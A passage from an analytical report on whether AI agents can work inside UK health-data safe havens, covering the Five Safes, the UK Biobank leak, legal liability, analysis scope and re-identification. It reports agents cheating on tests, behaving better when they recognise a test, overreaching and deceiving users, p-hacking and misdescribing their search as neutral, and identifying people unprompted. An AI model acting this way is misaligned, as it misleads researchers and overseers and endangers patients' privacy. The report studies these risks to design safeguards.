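Critics had noticed this gap before. The campaign group medConfidential had complained in its *Annex 4* that UK Biobank claimed to run a secure research environment "seemingly without output checking". *Trust without safeguards*, published by BMJ Group after the leak, argued that UK Biobank had shifted responsibility for confidentiality to individual researchers, who are not experts in disclosure risk. Jefferson and Smith (2026), in *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident*, blamed a reliance on contracts where technical controls were also needed.

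The committee could not independently verify the hospitals' accounts. If they are right, vetting failed because of borrowed logins, and the missing airlock made that failure so damaging.

### Agents on borrowed credentials

If an agent works through the epidemiologist's account, the log similarly shows her name even when the agent is acting. This case differs in that she would have set the agent to work herself, and it would not profit from selling the data. But if something went wrong, staff would need other evidence to work out which steps were hers.

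The proposed ONS criteria don't settle whether this is allowed. They would let the Authority withdraw accreditation from a researcher who enables access "by a non-accredited person", and they require each project to name all the researchers who will use the data. If an agent counts as a person, the epidemiologist would risk her accreditation by letting one read identifiable records. If it doesn't, these rules would let her run any number of agents on her account without naming them.

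Each agent could have its own account, tied to the researcher's but with narrower permissions, so that the log would separate her actions from the agent's. UK Biobank's experience suggests that this is worth doing but isn't enough, because a registered postgraduate with his own account could have exported the same files.

### Where published guidance puts AI

Published attempts to apply the Five Safes to AI have mostly applied "people" only to humans. *The Controls That Let You Work* goes through the framework question by question. Under "people", it asks whether researchers and security staff understand the tools, and it keeps humans accountable for the results. Under "data", it compares an outside AI service to a researcher who has signed no confidentiality agreement, and advises users to remove names before sending it anything. The guide therefore treats the same model as a tool under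 "people" and as an unvetted recipient under "data". It covers agents that choose their own tools only in an appendix.

The ONS consultation mentions AI only as part of the technical infrastructure of the organisations that prepare and hold the data. No haven appears to have accredited an AI agent. The current ONS rules would not allow it, since they require a degree or years of research experience, and a declaration that only a person can meaningfully accept.

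This leaves at least four ways to read an agent's place in the framework.

### The agent as a tool

Havens already let researchers use unaccredited software. If a statistics package produces a disclosive table, the haven holds the researcher responsible because she told the package what to do. An agent is also software that follows her instructions, so by this reasoning her accreditation covers it.

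An agent's instructions leave many choices to the agent. When the epidemiologist asks a statistics package for falls by age band, she has chosen the table, and the same command gives the same table every time. If she asks a resident agent whether the drug causes falls, the agent decides which tables to produce, and she can't vouch for its choices without seeing them.

Senior researchers already answer for juniors whose work they don't watch line by line, as a defender could point out. Under the ONS's provisional accreditation, a fully accredited colleague agrees to supervise someone's work and accept responsibility for breaches. But the junior must also pass the assessment and accept the declaration, so the supervisor's responsibility adds to the junior's own, whereas an agent has none. A supervisor can also keep track of two or three juniors much more easily than an agent that makes hundreds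 of decisions overnight.

Treating the agent as the researcher's tool works for assisted use, where she reviews each step before it runs. This view becomes less convincing the more the agent does between reviews.

### The agent as an accreditable user

Accreditation is supposed to predict whether someone will handle data safely. For a person, that prediction is based on a degree, an exam and a declaration. If tests could predict an agent's behaviour equally well, refusing to accredit it would look like prejudice.

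This argument is stronger than it may first appear, because Desai and colleagues also had little hard evidence for judging people, and no haven puts an applicant through 300 trial projects. A haven could know far more about an agent's past behaviour than about a new researcher's.

The human scheme relies on accountability as well as prediction. If the exam lets through someone careless, the haven knows who she is and she knows what she could lose. With an agent, the haven would have to rely almost entirely on tests, and the evidence so far suggests that they aren't good enough for that. Results may change with the instructions, the other agents' work or the next update, and some models may behave better because they recognise a test. Even at the best rate on Gray Swan's test, an agent would cheat in about eight of every thousand runs. The test runs were not attempts to release patient data,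 so the rate in a haven could be higher or lower.

A haven could still approve one version of a model, with fixed instructions, for one kind of task. That would be useful, but it would be more like certifying equipment than accrediting a researcher.

### The agent as part of the setting

On this reading, the haven treats the agent as equipment. Its staff already decide which software runs on its machines. They could choose a model, test it, keep it at a fixed version and limit what it can access, then offer it to every project as part of a safe setting. The ONS consultation treats AI in roughly this way. Staff would test the model once instead of leaving hundreds of researchers to judge it, and the haven would be accountable for the choice.

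The objection to treating an agent as part of the setting is that a setting exists to limit what its users can do, and the agent is one of the things it has to limit. Unlike a locked-down computer, an agent might decide to split a table by district. If the agent counts as part of the setting, the haven can answer the "people" question by pointing to the epidemiologist, even though she didn't choose the table.

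Approving the equipment also doesn't settle how people will use it. Green and Ritchie point out that people and settings affect each other. For example, a researcher with a haven-approved agent might reasonably assume that she needs to check less. A remote agent runs outside the haven, so the haven's approved setting would not contain it.

Haven staff should probably choose and test the model, as this reading suggests. They would still need a way to handle the decisions the agent makes once it is running.

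### The agent as an untrusted user

The last option is to admit the agent without trusting it. The haven assumes that the agent may be careless, break rules and misreport what it has done, and designs its other controls so that the agent can do little harm.

The evidence supports this argument's first claim, that havens can't yet establish an agent's intentions or deter it. Misreporting is also a realistic concern. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of cases in which agents acted against their users' wishes, lists 44 so far, and 25 of them involved both overreach and deception. The argument's second claim is that the Five Safes allow stronger controls to make up for a weak one, as they do for a public data file. The argument also depends on the other controls being strong enough in practice, which is much less certain.

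The records that an agent reads in a haven can still identify people, unlike those in a public file, so the protection would have to come mainly from "safe settings" and "safe outputs". UK Biobank's "safe people" controls were weak, and it had almost no other safeguards if they failed.

A haven can treat every agent as untrusted and still use conduct tests to choose its model, since some agents cheat much less than others. If the chosen model behaves well, the other controls will have less misconduct to catch.

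In their 2020 paper *Not fit for purpose*, Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts made a more general objection, calling the Five Safes fundamentally flawed. They argued that the framework treats risk as fixed over time, is disconnected from existing legal protections, and uses the language of safety without giving data owners any reason to prefer strong technical measures to weak ones. The last criticism matters most for an untrusted agent, because a haven could claim to have compensated for the lack of trust with an extra project form and another declaration from the supervising researcher, neither of which would stop a disclosive table from getting out.

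Green and Ritchie defend the framework by answering that "safe" is a scale. If so, a haven that relies on an extra form has used the framework badly. Jefferson and Smith make a similar defence in the case of UK Biobank. They see the leak mainly as a gap in oversight, because about 100 secure environments hold health data in the UK and no mandatory standard sets how strong their controls must be. Jefferson and Smith want independent accreditation of the environments themselves, based on existing standards.

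These replies are fair, but they imply that part of the criticism is right. UK Biobank could describe a measure under each of the five headings and still have no check on outgoing files. If a separate standard has to require that check, a haven can't use the Five Safes alone to judge whether it has done enough to make up for an untrusted agent.

The complaint about time is easier to answer in the rules than in the framework. The ONS consultation would let the Authority respond to new threats by suspending and reassessing the organisations that hold data. It would also let the Authority require researchers to take more training during their five-year accreditation. But it doesn't make the arrival of agents a reason to require that training, and a researcher who began using an agent in her second year would not have to report it under these criteria.

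## Who is legally responsible for what an agent does

In the UK, the Five Safes have no legal force of their own, so none of these four readings determines whether a haven may admit an agent. That depends on statutes, data protection law and the contracts that researchers sign. Their drafters had people and organisations in mind rather than AI agents.

### "Any person" in UK law

The Digital Economy Act 2017 lets UK public authorities release records for research. As passed, this power left out NHS bodies, so it covers tax or benefit records but not the epidemiologist's hospital admissions. Section 64, in the part of the Act headed *Digital government*, sets six conditions for releasing personal information:

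1. The records name nobody, and nobody is reasonably likely to work out who they are about.
2. Those who prepare the records take reasonable steps to prevent accidental or deliberate disclosure.
3. The release comes from the authority itself or from someone who prepared the records.
4. The research is accredited.
5. So is "any person" who prepares the records, receives them or uses them for research.
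6. Those who prepare or release the records have regard to a code of practice.

In British statutes, "person" normally covers companies and other organisations as well as human beings, but not software. Similarly, the Supreme Court ruled in *Thaler* in 2023 that an AI system could not be an inventor under patent law because an inventor had to be a human being.

On this reading, the Act neither requires nor allows an agent to be accredited. If a resident agent runs on the haven's own machines, the accredited researcher is still the only person using the records. A cautious lawyer might reply that Parliament wanted someone to vet every reader, and that an unvetted agent defeats that purpose. No court appears to have decided this. The first reading fits the Act's wording better. It would also mean that a researcher who let an agent read records had not let in a "non-accredited person" under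 the proposed ONS criteria.

Cloud models differ because the company that supplies them is a legal person. If records go to the supplier's servers, the supplier has received them and would need accreditation too. ONS's proposed criteria would also require the data to be prepared in the UK and researchers to be physically in the country when they use it, but they include no requirement about where an agent is located.

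The UK government's *Research Code of Practice and Accreditation Criteria* dates from 2018 and adds little on agents, and the legal duty is only to "have regard" to it. Section 66 of the Act is stricter. It restricts passing on personal information, and someone who breaks it commits a criminal offence if they knew the disclosure was forbidden or were reckless about it. "Personal information" here includes information about a company, so a table that exposed one firm's turnover could also break the rule.

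### "Approved users" of health data

For health records, policy and contracts mostly determine who is responsible. The UK government's policy on secure data environments gives access to "approved users", as does the government's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), published on 2 July. The genomic guidance covers how government-funded data holders should decide who gets access, which cyber and personnel security requirements apply, and what to consider when an application comes from abroad. According to the Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), the guidance relies on secure data environments and on protective measures based on the Five Safes.

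"User" leaves more room for software than "person" does, since computer systems routinely give accounts to programs. But personnel security means checks on people, and an agent has no background to check. The rules on foreign access are also a problem, because a British researcher might use a model hosted abroad, and this could send genomic data overseas even though nobody there had applied for it. A data holder would need to ask where the model is hosted when it approves the project.

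According to UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026), the UK Biobank platform will have to meet guidelines for secure data environments, which the Department of Health and Social Care was due to issue "soon" as of June. BioNews' *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026) reported that the platform would reopen in phases from September.

For now, a haven's own terms may decide who is responsible. Genomics England's *Data security*, for example, forbids users to share their login details "with others". "Others" surely means other people, but a researcher who gives an agent her password still lets something else act under her name. Havens should state explicitly whether they allow this.

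### "Natural persons" in EU law

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on the European Health Data Space* (2025), which sets up a common system for reusing health records, is worded more narrowly. Article 73 restricts access to a secure processing environment, the EU's term for a haven, to "authorised natural persons listed in the data permit", so neither a company nor an agent can be listed. The article applies from 26 March 2029, but the rules don't cover some kinds of data, including genomic data, until 2031.

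Read literally, Article 73 rules out a resident agent, because the agent reads the records itself. But the Regulation also provides for software, since applicants must describe the tools they need and the permit must include information about the tools available. An agent could be admitted as a tool that a listed person operates. That description is natural for assisted use but less convincing for an agent that works all weekend while the listed person is off work.

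Article 73 complicates this by requiring individual user identities and logs that show who did what. If an agent shared the researcher's account, the log would not make clear which of them did what, but giving the agent its own account might mean admitting a user who is not on the list. The European Commission must adopt detailed rules by 26 March 2027, including on the tools available to users. These rules could settle the question.

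Article 69 might offer a remote agent another route, since it lets an applicant ask for anonymised statistics without getting access to the records. A person or organisation has to apply, but an agent could draft the request. The authority has three months to assess a request and should, where possible, answer it within another three. An agent that learns by running its code and fixing the errors could hardly work at that pace.

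### Controllers, processors and model suppliers

Section 65 of the Digital Economy Act does not authorise disclosures that break data protection law, so a disclosure must comply with both. Data protection law assigns duties to controllers, who decide why and how to process personal data, and to processors, who handle the data on a controller's behalf and must follow its instructions. Both have to be people or organisations, so an agent's actions count as processing by whoever runs it.

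In the UK, the roles of controller and processor vary between havens. Genomics England's *Privacy notice* describes the organisation as a controller. Elsewhere, the researcher's university may be the controller and the haven its processor, or the two may make decisions together as joint controllers. For work inside a secure processing environment, Article 74 of the EU Regulation makes the health data user the controller and the public body that provides access its processor, which puts most of the responsibility for an agent on the user.

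A model supplier's role depends on what data it receives and what it does with them.

| How the model runs | Personal data that reach the supplier | Supplier's likely role |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on the haven's machines | None | None |
| Commercial model on the supplier's servers | Any records the agent reads | Processor, under a written contract |
| The same, but the supplier also trains its own models on the records | Any records the agent reads | Controller for the training |
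| Remote agent on the supplier's servers | None, unless a disclosive result gets through | None, or processor of that result |

### A disclosive table gets out

Suppose the epidemiologist's resident agent prepares forty tables over a weekend. One shows the two men over ninety-five in the small rural district. On Monday she opens a few and asks to release all forty. A busy checker approves them, the table showing the two men appears online with her paper, and a neighbour recognises them.

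The release request was hers, even though the agent chose the tables. Under terms like those of Genomics England, she should have considered the security of everything she prepared for the airlock, and she must not do anything that may reveal a participant's identity. The haven could suspend her for breaking either rule.

A prosecution is much less likely. Section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly disclose personal data without the controller's consent. She did not know about the cell. Recklessness generally means being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it. Her training would count against her, because she had learned that small cells can identify people. But she expected someone to check the tables, and the haven agreed to release them. The UK Biobank leak is a clearer case for this offence, because those exports look deliberate. The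 ICO's criminal investigators contacted UK Biobank on 29 April to find out whether a third party had broken section 170.

Her university would probably also be liable. If it is a controller, it needs suitable safeguards, which here might include a rule that researchers read whatever their agents produce. It must report the breach to the ICO within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The two men could claim compensation, including for distress. If the university had broken data protection law, it could avoid paying only by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the harm.

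A university could face heavier penalties under its contract with the data provider. UK Biobank treated the data exports as serious breaches of its agreements with the research institutions. It banned the project leads and their hospitals, even where somebody else had reportedly taken the data. A university could expect the same if an agent took the data.

The checker's approval is a second mistake, for which the haven is responsible, and it does not cancel the researcher's. If the haven is only a processor, it must tell the controller promptly and is liable for breaking its own duties or the controller's instructions. If both organisations are responsible for the same harm, the men can claim the full amount from either, and the organisations can then divide the cost.

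If the table had come from tax or benefit records, the haven would have further duties. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Digital Economy Act*, researchers' published outputs must be "disclosure controlled". Under the proposed ONS criteria, the haven would have to report the breach to the Authority without undue delay. The Authority could also suspend the whole project over a data breach relating to it, whoever was at fault.

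The supplier of the model has the least legal responsibility. The developer of an open-weight model never held the data, and its licence probably disclaims responsibility for what the model does. A cloud supplier acting as a processor has to keep the data secure and follow instructions, but it breaches neither duty if the agent chooses an age band badly. The haven could recover from the supplier only what the contract promised. Before signing, it should therefore ask for commitments such as notice of model updates and help with investigating incidents.

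### Can one person answer for an agent?

A university lawyer might conclude from this case that the law needs no change. The epidemiologist set the agent to work and sent the request, and under existing law a person or organisation is responsible for each failure. Exempting work done by agents would be dangerous, since researchers could then avoid blame by delegating more.

A researcher can't review everything her agent does. If it takes 2,000 steps over a weekend, reading them at one minute each would take her about 33 hours, so she would gain little from using the agent. Punishing her for a step she never saw seems unfair. The test for recklessness also gives her a small reason not to look, because it depends on the risks she knew about.

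This objection is convincing for the agent's steps but not for the tables. The researcher could read forty tables in a morning, and if the agent produced four thousand, she could ask to release fewer. It is therefore reasonable to hold her responsible for every table in her request, but less reasonable to hold her alone responsible for everything the agent did before that, such as opening files it did not need.

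Her university is better placed to answer for the rest. Organisations regularly take responsibility for work that no single manager saw, and a university can pay compensation and limit how many agents its researchers run. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, similarly argue from the UK Biobank leak that havens and audit logs need to be backed by institutions that remain accountable after they have granted or received access. The Health Research Authority expects a study's sponsor, the organisation with overall responsibility for it, to retain oversight of how data access fits into the research.

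Havens could write this division into their agreements without waiting for new legislation. The agreement would name the agent and its version, and the researcher would promise to read every output she asks to release. Her institution would be responsible for the agent's other actions, and the haven would be responsible for approving the model and checking the results. Even then, the agent might expose a patient's information although everyone took reasonable care. In that case, there might be nobody to punish, and the patient might not be entitled to compensation.

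## Approved projects and de-identified data when an agent chooses the analysis

An agreement about who is responsible for an agent must also state what the agent may study. The epidemiologist's approval rests on the public benefit of answering one question, whether the blood-pressure drug makes falls more likely. If a resident agent chooses the analyses, she may not know until Monday whether they all addressed that question.

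### When a finding leads away from the question

In *Requesting an amendment*, UK LLC, the haven for long-running population studies, requires every analysis to stay within the scope of the approved project. A researcher who feels that her question is shifting must apply for an amendment. Staff then decide whether the new question would need a new lay summary, the plain-English description of the project, and if so, they invite her to submit a new application. They take 12.5 days on average to handle a change of question. An earlier version of the rules, Evans's *Project Amendment Policy* (2023), left the final decision to the deputy director and asked researchers to keep amendments to a minimum.

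Suppose the agent is adjusting its analysis of falls for other illnesses when it finds that patients on the drug had fewer admissions for pneumonia, which nobody had planned to look for. It then compares doses and age groups, and by Sunday it has drafted a table. The finding could matter to patients, but a study of pneumonia would need a new lay summary, so UK LLC's rules would require the epidemiologist to apply again before anyone pursued it.

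These rules rely on the researcher to notice when her question changes. She would notice if she did the analysis herself, because she would have to decide to look at pneumonia. An agent can finish the second study before she knows it has begun, and long before anyone could review an amendment. A haven could therefore require agents to record unplanned associations without investigating them, and let the supervising researcher decide whether to apply for an amendment.

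Plenty of unplanned work is still within scope. If the agent checks whether falls are more common at higher doses, it is exploring the approved question and needs no new permission. The pneumonia study addresses a new question, so it needs permission even if the agent runs only one well-designed test. An agent could also compare users and non-users of the drug on every diagnosis in the extract. Most of those tests would fall outside the approval, and running so many would increase the risk of chance findings even if they were all approved.

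Some projects have approval to search widely. UK Biobank at first gave researchers specific datasets for questions they had set in advance. In 2016–17 it began to accept "hypothesis-generating" projects too, with broader datasets to explore. It looks for out-of-scope work by comparing each project's publications with its application, so it would miss an out-of-scope analysis that an agent ran but never reported.

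UK LLC's *Policy on use of AI models* requires applicants to explain how they will use AI and how they will keep the analyses within scope. Adding AI to an approved project requires ethical approval as a novel or contentious method, and ultimately a new application. These requirements would be worth keeping if UK LLC lifted its ban on bringing in pre-trained models.

### The cost of running many tests

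Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. If an agent tests the drug against 1,000 diagnoses that it does not affect, about 50 of them will therefore look significant. Even 20 independent tests of this kind have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive:

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

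Now suppose that the drug really affects 20 of the 1,000 diagnoses, and that each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The agent would find 16 real effects and about 49 false ones, so three-quarters of its significant results would be wrong.

The standard correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, the threshold becomes 0.005%, which removes nearly all the false positives but also many of the real effects. The correction also works only if every test is counted, and *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, warns that typical systems do not record the comparisons the agent discarded.

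An agent can mislead its researcher without running 1,000 tests. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated trials of an imaginary employment programme that had no effect. Each trial had 2,000 participants and outcomes such as earnings, debt and psychological distress. They asked agents to explore the data and report one "compelling, defensible finding". GPT-6 Luna reported a significant result in 97 of 99 trials. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 88% of trials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%.

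The agents' code was sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran the analyses Luna had chosen on new data that also contained no real effects, only 4.1% to 5.9% of the results were significant, about what chance would produce. The false findings came from choosing an analysis after seeing which ones looked promising. Asking for a compelling result encourages this, and an agent given a neutral question about one drug and one outcome would probably do it less. In a separate test on real data about the minimum wage, Sonnet showed no sign of favouring significant results, even though it was asked for the most compelling one.

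The problem has also appeared in ordinary use. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff analyse experiments comparing versions of a product. In several sessions, the agent suggested ways to get a positive result, such as removing data from unfavourable days. Analysts' time used to limit searches for a positive result, but an agent can make each extra comparison with almost no effort.

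Reading the final report is a poor way to detect a search like this. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposing beliefs about questions such as whether coffee is good for health. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models to the same data and chose one to report, which took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. Agents with opposing beliefs tended to reach opposing conclusions, yet 86% of the 160 reports passed a review by another AI model. Human experts examined 40 of them, and 31 had no major error according to a majority of their reviewers. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration part of the study with newer models and found that the assigned beliefs no longer made a difference. Even if newer models are less biased, a reviewer who sees only the chosen statistical model still can't tell what results the other 99 gave.

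### Plans, permissions and logs

A pre-registered analysis plan deals with this. Before the agent can access the records, the epidemiologist writes down what counts as a fall, which patients to include, which illnesses to adjust for and which comparison will answer the question. She must label anything else the agent finds as exploratory in her paper.

A vague plan leaves the agent too many choices. Miao and colleagues specified in advance the exact quantity the agents had to estimate, but the gap between opposing agents remained similar because they could still choose the sample and the adjustments. A complete plan would settle those choices too, but would remove some of the flexibility that makes an agent useful. That loss seems acceptable for a study like the one on falls, since agents do their best work on well-specified tasks anyway. A complete plan is less suited to an exploratory project,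 where the researcher could instead let the agent search one part of the records and test whatever it finds on another part it has never seen.

The haven could also use software to enforce the approved scope. A machine-readable scope might list the tables, variables, outcomes and age groups that the project may use, and the haven's database would reject any other query. This would work well against an agent that queried psychiatric diagnoses, but not against the pneumonia study, because the agent may need pneumonia admissions for a legitimate reason, such as measuring how frail a patient was before a fall. A filter that checks only columns can't distinguish an approved question from a new one that uses the same columns. Tighter rules would start to block sensible adjustments, and the epidemiologist would spend her time asking for exceptions.

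A log of every query could show that the agent examined 300 diagnoses before it reported one, which would let a reader discount the result. But one logged script can contain a loop that runs 1,000 tests, so the haven would have to count the tests inside scripts as well as the scripts. Somebody would also have to read the logs. The company behind the product experiments now audits completed sessions for signs of drift, such as searches across time periods and exclusions that someone added after seeing the results. A haven could do the same, though it would find drift only after it had happened.

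An agent's own account of its search is less reliable than the log. In a test on survey data about immigration and welfare, Luna ran the same regression on six outcomes, called this a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", and then picked the outcome with the clearest negative estimate. Gunsilius and colleagues also found that agents' own corrections for multiple tests didn't solve the problem, because the agents chose which tests to correct for after looking at the data.

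Their proposed remedy is to replay the agent. After it has chosen an analysis, they reset it and run it again on many random subsets of the data. If it picks the same analysis more often when the result looks significant, they correct the original p-value, the probability behind the 5% threshold:

$$p_{\text{corrected}} = p \times \frac{\Pr(\text{agent picks the analysis} \mid \text{result at least as significant})}{\Pr(\text{agent picks the analysis})}.$$

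In the immigration test, the fraction was 2.42, so a p-value of 0.012 became 0.030. In the simulated trials with no real effects, the correction cut Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%.

This took 640 replays for each trial. Replaying a weekend-long analysis that many times on one machine would take about 12 years of weekends, although a haven with enough computers could run many replays at once. In 19 of the 99 trials, the agent did not choose the original analysis in any replay, so there was nothing to base an estimate on. When Gunsilius and colleagues added a modest real effect to the data, the replay method detected it 49% of the time, compared with 79% for a test chosen in advance. The method also assumes that nobody changed the agent's instructions after seeing early results, which a supervising researcher may well do. Replay is probably most useful for checking a short, unplanned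 analysis, while a plan remains the better choice when the question is known.

### What an agent may already know about patients

A project that searches widely needs more variables, which makes patients easier to identify. "Safe data" relies partly on pseudonymisation, which doesn't protect patients from readers who already know enough about them to pick out their records.

An epidemiologist in Bristol who reads records from rural Scotland will recognise almost nobody. A language model might identify more people, because it was trained on public text that includes news reports and biographies. Suppose a newspaper reported that a 91-year-old former mayor broke a hip at a civic dinner. The epidemiologist has never heard of this, but the report may be in the model's training data, and an age, a month and a district could be enough to match it to the patient's record.

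In an April 2026 BMJ editorial, *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, Rocher and Morley point out that UK law already takes outside knowledge into account. Under the ICO's guidance, data count as personal if someone could identify people in them using public resources and standard investigative techniques. They criticise UK Biobank for stressing that its data were "de-identified" after researchers had accidentally posted files online. One file contained hospital diagnoses and dates for over 400,000 participants. The *Guardian* correctly identified one participant from two easily known facts.

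### Experiments on re-identification

In 2026, several groups measured how well language models can identify people from records or text that contain no direct identifiers. The most striking results came from agents that could search the web. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 redacted interviews with scientists to specific published works. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested agents on pseudonymous online profiles. The agents correctly identified the people behind 25% to 67% of the profiles, and 70% to 90% of the names they gave were right.

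A haven without internet access would prevent these searches, so a model's ability to identify people from memory matters more for an agent working inside one. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested this ability with 822 artificial interviews about people's work. They based each interview on the public details of a real person whose name they knew, and removed the direct identifiers. Without web search, three open-weight models named the right person in 15% to 28% of the interviews. With search, the best models reached about 48%.

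These people were easier to identify than most patients because they had all introduced themselves on a public internet forum and linked to pages about themselves, and the models were instructed to identify them. Most people over eighty who have had a fall have left far less information online. The result is therefore weak evidence about the average patient, but it is a reason to worry about patients who have been in the news, and about a haven that relies on having no internet connection.

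Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, used data closer in form to medical records. They took the film ratings of 1,000 anonymous Netflix users and gave agents a few of one user's ratings, with some of the scores and dates slightly wrong. With two ratings, GPT-5 found the right user 79.2% of the time, compared with 53.3% for Claude 4.5 and 56.0% for a matching method specialists had designed by hand. A patient's prescriptions and admissions are also a series of dated events, so knowing roughly when two of them happened might help an agent considerably to identify the patient, though in a haven the agent would search many more than 1,000 people.

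An agent can also identify someone when nobody has asked it to. Ko and colleagues gave agents two small tables, one anonymous and one not, with a single person in both. They asked an ordinary analytical question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 worked out who the shared person was in 70% to 80% of cases, depending on the type of data, and GPT-5 in up to 25%. The tables had only ten rows each, which made this much easier than it would be in a hospital extract. These models date from 2025, and current ones may be better at it.

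In the same experiment, instructions to protect privacy cut Claude's average rate from 77% to 7%, but also made it slightly worse at the task. On 143 of Wen and Li's interviews, such instructions cut the average rate across models from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the cases where a model with these instructions withheld the name, it had already come across the name in its searches. A haven should give these instructions because they have little downside, but they don't justify leaving extra detail in the data.

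None of these experiments used real patients' records, and there is little good evidence on those. UK Biobank's oversight committee complained of "a lack of hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" in research on the subject. It called for a statistical analysis of the risk that accounts for the latest AI models (it named Claude and Mythos), rare diseases and participants' social media posts. It also wants UK Biobank to commission outside research jointly with other holders of health data.

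UK Biobank says it knows of no participant who has been identified without their cooperation, which is some reassurance given how many researchers have had the data. However, someone who recognised a neighbour's record would have little reason to report it. An agent might match a record to a name in the middle of a long task and never mention it, so the haven would be even less likely to find out.

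### Giving the agent less

The most dependable protection is to leave out details that the agent doesn't need. UK Biobank withholds unedited free text, rare occupations and the names of hospitals. It gives a participant's location only to the nearest square kilometre, or to ten kilometres in sparsely populated areas. If a researcher needs something more precise, UK Biobank may work out and supply the relevant fact, such as whether someone had a managerial job.

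The same approach would suit the study of falls. Suppose the extract covers 100,000 patients who fell, and the haven can choose how precisely to supply each of five details about them.

| Detail | Fine version | Coarse version |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 categories | 2 categories |
| Age | 20 single years | 4 bands |
| Place | 50 districts | 5 regions |
| Date of fall | 60 months | 5 years |
| Drug | 10 drugs | On the drug or not |
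| Possible combinations | 1,200,000 | 400 |
| Average patients per combination | 0.08 | 250 |

In the fine version, patients who share a combination would mostly do so by coincidence. In the coarse version, a typical patient shares one with hundreds of others, though a man over ninety-five in a thinly populated region may still stand out. This version also leaves out the timing, which the epidemiologist needs to tell whether the fall came after the prescription. Staff could give the agent the number of days between the two without the dates.

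A haven can measure how much protection de-identification still provides. *PrivMeSA* (2026) tests a medical system whose AI models send one another messages about a patient. It collects the details in the messages, such as age and vital signs, and counts how many of 205,504 emergency patients match them. It treats ten or fewer matches as a risk, following an American rule against publishing data on very small groups. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) cites a similar limit from Ontario's privacy regulator, a re-identification risk of 0.09, or about one in eleven. Both limits come from rules on releasing data, and a full extract with every prescription and admission would exceed the permitted risk for nearly every patient. The limits would be more useful for checking an agent's notes, or the few variables it receives for one task.

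Synthetic data would protect patients further, since the agent would not see any real patient's records. Simple synthetic records copy the layout of the tables and little else, so an agent can use them to write and debug its code. More realistic ones also preserve the relationships between variables, but they may reproduce unusual patients' records too closely, so staff would have to check for this before treating the data as safe.

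Simple synthetic data have a second advantage for the falls study. If the drug and falls are unrelated in the synthetic records, the agent can't use the real answer to choose its analysis. The epidemiologist could approve the finished code and have the haven run it once on the real records, which would make the code a detailed analysis plan. But real hospital data contain ambiguities that synthetic data leave out, such as ward doses that look like prescriptions, so the first run will often fail or select the wrong patients.

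For those repairs, the agent could work on a small sample of real records in which staff had randomly shuffled who took the drug. Gunsilius and colleagues did something similar with data from real trials to create studies with no true effect. The agent would encounter the real coding problems without learning whether the drug was linked to falls. The sample would still need the same protection as the full extract, because shuffling one column does not hide who the patients are.

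## Where the agent runs and what it can reach

An agent can start with synthetic or shuffled records, but at some stage its code has to run on real patients' records. It then matters where the agent's language model runs. The agent's tools open files and run code next to the data, but the model that chooses each step can run on another machine, in the same building or in another country. The agent's software has to send the model all the information it needs to choose those steps.

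### Why a cloud model breaks the seal

Suppose the epidemiologist's haven let her use a commercial agent whose model runs on the developer's servers. She asks it to check the dates of the falls. The agent prints twenty patients' rows, and its software sends them out of the haven in a message to the model, called a prompt, to find out what to do next. Models keep no memory between prompts, so the software normally resends the conversation at every step. If the rows appear at step 10 of a 200-step session, the next 190 prompts may all contain them.

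A trained checker reads even a single table before a researcher can take it out of the safe haven. Nobody reads the prompts her agent sends, and nobody could, since it may send one every few seconds. She could tell the agent never to print rows, but an error message can still quote a patient's record, and an agent that can't look at the data will make more mistakes with it.

Havens can avoid these unchecked transfers by running the model themselves or by keeping the agent away from the records. A private cloud, where a supplier runs the model under contract, allows the transfers but limits what happens to the data afterwards.

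| | Local open-weight model | Private cloud model | Remote agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leaves the haven unchecked | Nothing | Every prompt, to servers that the contract covers | Nothing |
| Main costs | Graphics processors and staff to run them | Usage fees, legal work and security reviews | Dummy data, and staff to check results |
| Model quality | As good as the hardware allows | Close to the best available | The best available |
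| Wait for a result from real records | Seconds or minutes | Seconds or minutes | Often days, if the agent itself needs the result |

### Local and private cloud models

Memory is the main limit on a local model. The machine has to hold all of the model's parameters at once, so roughly

$$\text{memory} = \text{number of parameters} \times \text{bytes per parameter}.$$

Gemma 4 31B, the best of the small models in the British survey test, has 31 billion parameters, which take up 62 gigabytes at two bytes each. Compressing them to half a byte each reduces this to about 16 gigabytes, which fits on one good graphics card, but the model loses some accuracy. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes even after compression, and therefore a server with several very expensive cards. University College London researchers, writing for DARE UK, name Kimi-K3 as an open-weight model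 that most researchers' equipment can't run. They want havens to provide local models centrally, which makes sense because one server can serve many projects.

A haven can also rent the hardware. *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government* (Lambert, 2025) describes how the Department for Business and Trade ran open-weight models on Amazon's cloud, inside a private network cut off from the public internet. Amazon supplies the computers, but the department chooses and controls the model. Fifteen people tried the system without critical problems. Cost was one of the biggest challenges, and the department reduced it by sharing the machines between teams.

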